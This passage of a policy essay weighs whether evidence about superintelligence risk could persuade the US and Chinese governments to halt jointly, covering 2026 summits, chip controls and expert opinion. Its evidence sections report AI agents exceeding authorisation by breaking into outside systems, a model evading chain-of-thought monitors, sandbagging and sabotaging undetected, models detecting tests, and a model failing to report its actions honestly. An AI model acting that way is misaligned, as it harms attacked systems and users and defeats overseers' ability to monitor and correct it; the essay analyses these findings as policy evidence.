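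On 25 September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It also announced a separate channel for incidents. Neither measure is binding, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

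American officials now use "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not mean that the two governments discussed the machine that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that the two leaders agreed to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump wrote that AI was "poorly and inaccurately named". VOA has adopted the new term and even calls Hugging Face, a website where developers share ordinary AI models, an "SI platform".

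China's Foreign Ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could discuss the matter further, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The ministry neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim that Xi liked the term. Trump's preference for the dialogue's title and China's polite response to it are not evidence that either leader fears an uncontrollable superintelligence.

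Before the summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed uncontrolled behavior by AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026). Agents built on American models had broken into outside systems that summer, so both governments had a recent example. This discussion is the closest thing in the public record to a shared official fear of loss of control. But operators can shut down an agent that breaks into a website, so a government may worry about such agents and still expect its engineers to control their successors.

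Much about the channel remains open. The White House gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would disclose, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out. Several analysts told VOA how they would fill the gaps:

- Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, expects one trigger to be an agent that gains unauthorised access to systems in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents.
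- Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, wants news of any incident that touches nuclear command systems to reach both leaders quickly.

Both governments would still be functioning after any of these incidents and could talk about it. Such a channel might help stop a frightened government from mistaking an escaped system for an attack, which players did in one of RAND's games.

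### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November and continued talking over lunch. Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, both leaders called for cooperation on the technology, but its account describes no specific safety mechanism.

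Bessent also said that the presidents had agreed to involve humans in any military decision that uses SI, and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". No written statement from the talks included this, and Xi's reported words were broader and did not mention the military. The agreement would extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to other military operations. It concerns what commanders delegate to machines, which is a separate issue from the risk that they lose control of a machine despite trying to keep it.

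It is unclear whether officials met separately for the exchange promised for November. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the presidents talked about AI there. Nobody has publicly described a session at which the two sides compared testing methods or discussed recent incidents. Before the summit, experts told VOA that even a first exchange of information about incidents, safety practices and each side's view of the risks would count as success. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University, called such a conversation "the low-hanging fruit". The public results of Shenzhen fall short of that standard, although officials may have exchanged more in private.

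The two governments agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", and the presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that both promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough. Before the September summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) noted that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda, and its full headline cautioned against ruling out the two leaders slowing AI down.

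### How the gap affects the talks

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

In the earlier model, at a *q* of 20%, a distant laggard needs only 14% confidence that the leader will halt, while a state that thinks it has caught up needs 44%. If China thought it had caught up, it would still prefer a joint halt, but it would have less to gain from one and would want more proof of American restraint. At a *q* of 90%, catching up would hardly matter. McGuire's observation that the gap complicates talks is therefore also indirect evidence that the two governments still think someone might win.

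Some supporters of dialogue value it as a way to help Washington compete. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, argued in July that talks let Washington see where China is going with AI, understand its vulnerabilities and learn how to "exploit" them. If Chinese officials suspect that this is the purpose of the dialogue, they will say less. Triolo likewise expects the channel to last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

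Bessent tries to avoid the problem by keeping safety and competition apart. He said the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". Similarly, War on the Rocks says September's steps would neither restrain innovation nor change the balance of AI power. This separation makes small agreements possible while the rivalry continues. A halt to superintelligence could not be kept separate from competition, because it would stop the most advanced part of it.

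### Words and actions

Leaders have reasons to hide their fear of superintelligence. A president who admitted that it might kill everyone would alarm investors and voters. He would also weaken his bargaining position, because the other side would know that he badly wanted a halt and could not credibly threaten to walk away. Some of the tough language in September may have been a bargaining tactic, which is how Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, presents Bessent's remark.

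Leaders also have reasons to feign fear of losing control. The country that is behind gains if talk of shared danger persuades the country ahead to slow down, and it can call for human control without giving anything up. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, governments determined to arm call themselves doves for this reason. Xi's statements could be sincere, but a Chinese government that intended to overtake the United States would also have good reason to make them.

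How much a statement reveals about a leader's beliefs depends on who else would make it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a leader believes controlling AI is impossible. If 90% of leaders with that belief would call for human control of AI, and 80% of those without it would too, hearing the call raises the chance only to 11%. If 20% of leaders with the belief would say that nothing else mattered if a rival pulled ahead, compared with 70% of the others, hearing that lowers the chance from 10% to 3%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why Xi's words are weak evidence for the belief and Bessent's are fairly strong evidence against it.

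Actions that require a sacrifice are harder to fake than statements. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips to stop Chinese firms from renting them through data centres in third countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The Chinese government said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

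The rule alone would fit a government that feared a Chinese superintelligence would escape. The exemption fits that fear less well, because it lets American companies keep building abroad. A plan that Trump described to Fox News that week also fits it less well. Under that plan, China might buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. This would keep China a certain distance behind, but someone worried about an uncontrollable system would care how capable the chips were, regardless of whether American ones were better.

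The Trump administration was also weighing the AI gap against trade and a pleasant summit. According to American media, Trump had delayed tougher chip limits, and he told reporters he would not follow the advice that "you want to insult China just before you get there." Bessent complained about the delays, but neither side of the dispute appears to have been arguing about loss of control.

China's protests against the chip rules are equally ambiguous. They show that Beijing wants the hardware, which it could use for factories, weapons or a superintelligence. Its five-year plan and efforts to make its own chips show that it wants to close the gap in AI generally. It would be more revealing if either government stopped its own most advanced projects for fear of losing control, but neither has announced that it will.

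Both leaders could still be more frightened than they appear, but such hidden fear would do little to bring about a halt, because each can see only the other's speeches and chip policies. An American president who privately put *q* at 50%, and feared defeat as much as Bessent's words imply, would need to be 53% confident that Xi would halt. Xi's plans for the commanding heights would not give him that confidence, nor would Trump's promise to let nobody stifle the technology reassure Xi.

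## What evidence could convince both governments

For shared fear to bring about a halt, evidence would have to convince both leaderships of the danger and show each that the other was convinced. Rendall and colleagues argue that policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence because they lack concrete evidence and experience in dealing with it.

Persuasive evidence would have to meet four tests:

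- Relevance: it bears on future superintelligence, and not only on faults in present systems.
- Checkability: each government's own experts can confirm it.
- Common knowledge: each government knows that the other has seen it.
- Motive: it doesn't look like a rival's tactic.

How strong the evidence must be depends on which version of the argument it has to support. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that control would fail. Raising its estimate to 20% would take evidence 2.25 times as likely to appear if control would fail as if it would succeed, and raising it to 90% would take evidence 81 times as likely. In the earlier examples, a leader that puts the risk at 20% still needs considerable assurance that its rival will halt, while one that puts it at 90% needs almost none. It is therefore much easier to find evidence that a joint halt is worth having than evidence that the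 lead is unimportant.

### Warnings that look like tactics

If American officials tell Beijing they have found strong evidence that nobody could control a superintelligence, Chinese officials may suspect a plan to lock in the American lead. If Beijing gives the same warning, American officials may suspect that China wants them to slow down while it catches up. The AI gap can therefore stop the two governments from believing each other, even when loss of control would harm both equally.

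A government's warning is weaker evidence if it would probably have given the warning anyway, and the same is true of Xi's calls for human control. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has found such signs, and a 90% chance that the rival would say so if it had. If a rival without evidence would bluff only 5% of the time, hearing a warning raises the government's estimate from 20% to 82%. If it would bluff half the time, the estimate rises only to 31%.

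A government that is bluffing about its fear of superintelligence might want its rival to stop while it keeps building in secret, or it might want a genuine freeze at present capabilities, which would suit the leader. A laggard has more reason to try building in secret. If the leader starts with a 90% chance of winning and the laggard with 10%, and a lone builder always wins, secret building raises the laggard's chance by 90 percentage points and the leader's by only 10. Inspections can expose secret building, but they can't show that a freeze is fair. A leader could make its warning more believable by offering a ceiling that lets the other side catch up, and a laggard could do so by opening its own data centres first.

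The United States faced this suspicion in 1946, when it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. It offered to give up its bombs only once a system of inspection and control was in place. The Soviet Union, which had no bombs yet, saw the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly and wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. Both governments knew from Hiroshima and Nagasaki that the weapons were dangerous, but they still failed to agree.

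Officials can be just as suspicious of their own country's companies. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". If the White House doubts an American company's motives, Beijing is unlikely to trust that company's warnings.

Practical help may be more convincing than a warning. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They think sharing solutions to alignment would likewise signal a wish to cooperate. But a solution to alignment is also evidence that control is possible, so sharing it could make Beijing trust American motives more while weakening the fear that would sustain a halt.

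### Agents that broke into outside systems

The most concrete evidence so far comes from 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from their developers' test environments. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, they also broke into a German coding forum, Australia's Medicare system and a service that distributes Ruby software, and targeted websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI also found more than 50 cases in which agents had posted images from ChatGPT users on photo-sharing sites.

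In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains the Hugging Face attack as a failure of generalisation. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people, but otherwise exceeded what OpenAI had authorised and violated the spirit of values they had learned in other settings. This is somewhat relevant to superintelligence, which would face situations even further from its training.

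But humans were still in charge afterwards and could investigate what had gone wrong. If premise 1 is true, nobody could investigate the only incident that would prove it, so governments will have to judge from less serious ones.

The incidents are easier to check than a company's own tests, because the organisations that the agents attacked have their own records. They are also closer to common knowledge, since they were in the news and American officials discussed uncontrolled agents with Chinese officials before the September summit. Beijing is unlikely to think that an American company embarrassed itself to slow China down. But it might conclude that American companies are careless and that Chinese ones would do better, which would be a reason not to slow down.

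The official response has been modest. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, but *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) describes it as little more than an open line between Bessent and He Lifeng, with no standing body of technical experts. The incidents persuaded the two governments to tell each other about trouble but not to stop building more capable systems, much as Tan predicts for lesser disasters.

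Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that deadly mistakes by military AI will recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He says there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war, and he wants people to work them out before such a catastrophe. Scenarios of an escaped superintelligence could serve the same purpose, but only if officials found the assumptions believable.

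### What developers find in their own models

Developers know more about their systems than anyone else, and their findings from 2026 were mixed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). But the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

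OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act. Astra has more control over what it writes there than its predecessor did, and it is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and it stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring.

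Pachocki gives three reasons why reading the chain of thought is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. He hopes monitors with direct access to a network's internal activity will help. But he thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

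This trend is more relevant to superintelligence than any single break-in, because it suggests that oversight gets harder as models become more capable. A competitor's choices could make oversight harder still. OpenAI built Astra with looped transformers, which run information through the same layers of a network several times and can do more reasoning before producing any words. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed mainly because other companies might take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard.

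OpenAI then shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model fell short on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done. Giving up a launch costs money, so it is harder to fake than a warning. But according to Engadget, OpenAI plans to look for the cause and train the same underlying model to behave better. It would not do this if it believed control was impossible.

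Anthropic's assessments are more reassuring. In July its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated the company's judgement that an earlier and more capable model, Claude Fable 5, posed "very low alignment risk". The card reported no new properties of concern in Opus 5. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praised the thoroughness of that earlier card but argued that some of its verdicts, including another rating of "very low", were more confident than the methods justified. It did not claim that the model was unsafe.

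There is also evidence that AI can help with alignment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems invent training methods and data to correct ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced all ten without much loss of general ability. The improvement carried over to a test that the automated researchers hadn't trained on, to audits of longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Ideas from experienced human researchers did not improve the results.

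If AI can do alignment research, progress in AI may bring progress in control, which is a real reason to lower *q*. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks can already measure, and a superintelligence might fail in a way that nobody has thought to measure. Tests can miss failures even in present models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed, then restored limited access once it had built new tests and safeguards.

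Good test results are also weaker evidence than bad ones. Rendall and colleagues note that current models can often detect tests and sometimes adapt their behaviour. Suppose a safe model passes an audit 95% of the time and an unsafe one that detects the audit passes 80% of the time. A government that initially considered the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe would be 54% confident that it was safe after a pass, and 20% confident after a failure.

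Both governments can read what developers publish, but neither can easily check it, and checking is harder for China because the models and their training records are in the United States. Both also have reason to doubt developers' motives, whether a developer reports low risk or warns of danger. A low risk rating helps to sell a model. A call to slow down from the leading company may look like an attempt to keep its lead, particularly since Pachocki also writes that OpenAI is directing its research towards self-improving AI as the only way to stay at the frontier.

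### Arguments that control is impossible in principle

A proof would avoid many of these problems, because experts in Beijing and Washington could check it without seeing anyone's data centre. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues offered one in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021):

1. Suppose a perfect safety checker exists, which can tell whether any given program would harm humans.
2. Take any ordinary program and add a harmful action that happens only if the program finishes running.
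3. To judge the new program, the checker has to work out whether the ordinary program ever finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can work this out for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist.

The usual reply is that engineers need to check only the program they intend to run, not every possible program, and that they may be able to design it so that they can prove things about it. The proof that no checker works for every program also applies to ordinary software, which people control well enough. It rules out a universal guarantee but gives no reason to think any particular superintelligence would escape.

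Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues more broadly in *Control Inversion* (2025) that humans couldn't control a superintelligence. He defines control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He gives three reasons. If a superintelligence had reason to resist, humans would lose to something faster and better at strategy. Even if it meant well, it would think so fast and in such depth that humans could only approve plans they didn't understand. Competition would also push developers to delegate more and more decisions to it.

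Each point has a reply. A well-aligned system might welcome correction, so humans would face a losing fight only if alignment had already failed. Competition is a reason to avoid a race, but it can't show that a slow joint project would fail. As for speed and depth, humans might use trusted AI systems to check somewhat stronger ones, then use those to check even stronger ones.

Experiments can partly test whether such a chain would hold. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues had weaker models try to oversee stronger ones in four games. They then estimated how well the best chain of overseers would do against a system that would normally beat the weakest overseer about ten times out of eleven. The estimated success rate was 52% in a debate game but only 9% to 14% in the other three, and it fell as the stronger system improved. The games are simple, and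 better methods might raise these figures, but researchers in either country can repeat such experiments to measure how control changes with capability.

Aguirre's point about speed and depth would matter to governments even if no disaster followed. If humans couldn't direct even a benevolent superintelligence, the state that built it would gain no power over its rival. In the earlier formula, *V* and the crossover would then both be zero, so any chance of doom would be reason enough not to build. The loss from defeat, *L*, would also be zero, because the rival couldn't direct its system either. Neither the size of the lead nor trust in the other side would then matter. Persuading leaders that humans couldn't direct a superintelligence may therefore be enough to deter them from building one.

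Fearon, a sceptic about AI's military effects, suggests some limits on any AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He writes that it couldn't break the laws of physics, predict the result of a coin toss that a general makes in private, or forecast whether two countries will go to war in a given year. An adversary could exploit such limits, for instance by disconnecting vital systems from outside networks. But Fearon admits that he isn't sure what anyone could do about an AI that can brainwash or blackmail the people who run those systems.

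He also warns that sensible policy discussion becomes impossible if people may assume AI can have any power physics allows. The only rational course would then be to destroy all work on AI at once, by force if necessary. Racing to get such powers first would make little sense, he adds, because nobody could trust even their own government with them. This is close to the argument that nobody can win, but he uses it to show what follows from assuming too much. Officials who share his impatience may reject any argument that depends on AI having unlimited powers.

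### Counting experts

Leaders who can't judge the technical arguments may ask how many experts accept them. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Rendall and colleagues report that 40% of them saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. However, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5% on most versions of the question, which is below the 10% crossover in the earlier examples. A government that accepted the 5% estimate would want to build even if its rival halted, unless it considered doom more than 19 times as bad as victory is good.

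The wording of the questions also made a large difference. The researchers gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but didn't expect full automation of every occupation until 2116. Their nationality may matter too. In a similar survey in 2016, the typical Asian respondent expected human-level AI in about 30 years, while the typical North American expected it in 74. Two governments that consulted their own experts could therefore reach quite different views.

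The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) tries to give governments a common account of the science. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the more than 100 experts who contributed, and the advisory panel included members nominated by some 30 governments, including China's. The report describes experts as sharply divided over how likely loss of control is, so it justifies concern about the danger but not certainty. TIME reported that the United States, which had backed the previous edition, declined to back this one.

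A warning from one prominent person can attract more attention than a survey. In the essay that prompted Ansari's call for a ban, Alexandr Wang wrote that the remaining gaps before AI greatly surpasses humans in every field are in specialised knowledge, "plumbing and experimentation", and no longer in intelligence. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he also called "lazy" the view that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to develop it safely.

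Wang is hard to dismiss as a habitual alarmist. In January 2025, when he ran the data company Scale AI, he told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win the AI war. Chinese officials may remember this and wonder whether he has changed his mind or is only trying a different tactic. In a follow-up post, he praised Meta's safety record and Mark Zuckerberg's call for every laboratory to put most of its computing power into serving customers instead of self-improving AI. Competitors who rely more on self-improvement could see that proposal as an attempt to slow them down.

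The lawmakers who responded to Wang also cited other scientists. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders referred to Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10–20%. Most of that range is above the crossover in the earlier examples, but a government could accept Hinton's estimate and still think that someone would probably win the race.

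Anyone who wants to discount such warnings can also cite Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and Wang's former colleague at Meta. He has long argued that large language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, and he expects engineers to build controllable goals and guardrails into the designs that eventually do. If he is right, the misbehaviour of today's models is weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave, because a superintelligence would work differently.

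Fearon questions whether anyone can usefully define superintelligence, but says he has no considered view on whether AI systems could themselves become a threat. Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, just as viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine.

Fearon mainly argues that AI won't undo nuclear deterrence. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion by much stronger countries. He expects nuclear powers to stay secure against a rival with superior AI, since they could hide weapons, add decoys or deliver bombs by other means. Military planners in both countries could test this claim with methods they already trust. If accepting it halved both the value of victory and the cost of defeat in the earlier example, a leader that put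 *q* at 20% would need to be only 34% confident that its rival would halt, down from 59%. A government could therefore become more willing to halt without learning anything new about alignment.

### Scientists from both sides

Joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists are the evidence least open to suspicion about motive, because neither government can dismiss them as the other's invention. In March 2024, Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others met in Beijing and agreed on "red lines" for AI. They said no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or take actions that unduly increase its power. In July 2025, the same group met in Shanghai and called for red lines that governments could verify.

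Each government can also ask a signatory it trusts. Xi exchanged letters with Yao in 2024 and praised his work, so Beijing may be more likely to listen to Yao than to any foreigner. Findings about nuclear winter also reached Washington and Moscow through each country's own scientists. But those scientists had climate models that others could rerun, while the AI statements record what their signatories believe and don't establish whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

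The Singapore Consensus, which came out of a conference in April 2025, turned this common ground into a research agenda. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including researchers from leading American and Chinese institutions. The agenda covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems, and monitor and control those systems once they are in use. It shows that American and Chinese researchers can agree on what to study. Much of it concerns how to achieve control, so its supporters evidently think control may be possible.

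Shared testing would provide data that joint statements lack. In the Kreps and colleagues volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that governments might resist it because military and civilian AI are often the same, so inspectors could not verify limits on one without learning military and economic secrets about the other. In 2025, Ben Bucknall and colleagues thought verification methods and shared protocols might be suitable areas for rivals to cooperate safely on AI safety research, because work on them need not reveal much about either side's best systems.

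One-sided testing is already possible to some extent. It is easier for Americans because many Chinese developers let anyone download their models, while leading American companies mostly keep theirs private. Yang notes that by September 2026 Chinese models handled most of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. In September 2025 a US government centre tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them less capable and less secure than American ones. The Commerce Secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI, so Chinese officials had good reason to treat the tests as a sales pitch, whether or not the findings were accurate.

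Two teams could avoid this by agreeing on the tests beforehand, running them separately on the same downloadable models and publishing the results whatever they were. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when they tested each other's public models and published what they found. For evidence about superintelligence, American and Chinese teams could repeat the oversight games with each new generation of models. They would need to agree in advance which results would count as a sign that control was falling behind, because otherwise each government could choose the interpretation that suited it.

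### How officials respond to evidence

No published study seems to examine what changes senior American or Chinese officials' minds about loss of control. Research on other subjects suggests that more reports may not help. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) gave almost a thousand Danish local politicians data on the performance of public services. Those who received more evidence against their beliefs relied more on their existing attitudes, whereas ordinary citizens did not.

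Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville (2023) studied how policymakers, including World Bank staff, update their beliefs in response to the results of development programmes. The policymakers responded more to good news than to bad, and paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. If presidents' advisers do the same, they will give too much weight to a "very low" risk rating and too little to a report that monitoring is getting harder.

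Officials can act on research under the right conditions. Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) told Brazilian mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and the share of towns using such letters rose by 10 percentage points. Letters are cheap to send, and a mayor could act without knowing whether a rival town had read the same study. Halting the development of superintelligence would require a large sacrifice, and each president would need to know what the other had concluded.

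None of the evidence available in 2026 meets all four tests:

| Kind of evidence | Relevance | Checkability | Common knowledge | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Break-ins by AI agents** | Partial: the faults may be fixable | Partial: victims have their own records | Strong | Strong, though each side may blame the other's carelessness |
| **Developers' warnings** | Moderate: oversight seems to weaken as models improve | Weak, especially for China | Strong | Mixed: shelving a model is costly, but calls to slow down may protect a lead |
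| **Developers' reassurances** | Weak: they cover present models and known failures | Weak, especially for China | Strong | Weak: they help to sell models |
| **Arguments from principle** | Strong if sound, but the proof is too general and the rest is disputed | Strong for a proof, weaker for informal arguments | Possible, since anyone can read them | Fairly strong: the reasoning doesn't depend on who offers it |
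| **Expert opinion** | Direct, but divided | Weak: others can count opinions but not confirm them | Partial: leaders may listen to different experts | Mixed: some experts work for competitors |
| **Joint scientific statements** | Direct, but they don't claim that control is impossible | Partial: each side can question its own signatories | Strong among scientists, unclear among leaders | Strong |
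| **Shared tests (proposed)** | Potentially strong if they track oversight as models improve | Strong | Strong if both governments take part | Strong if both agree on the tests first |
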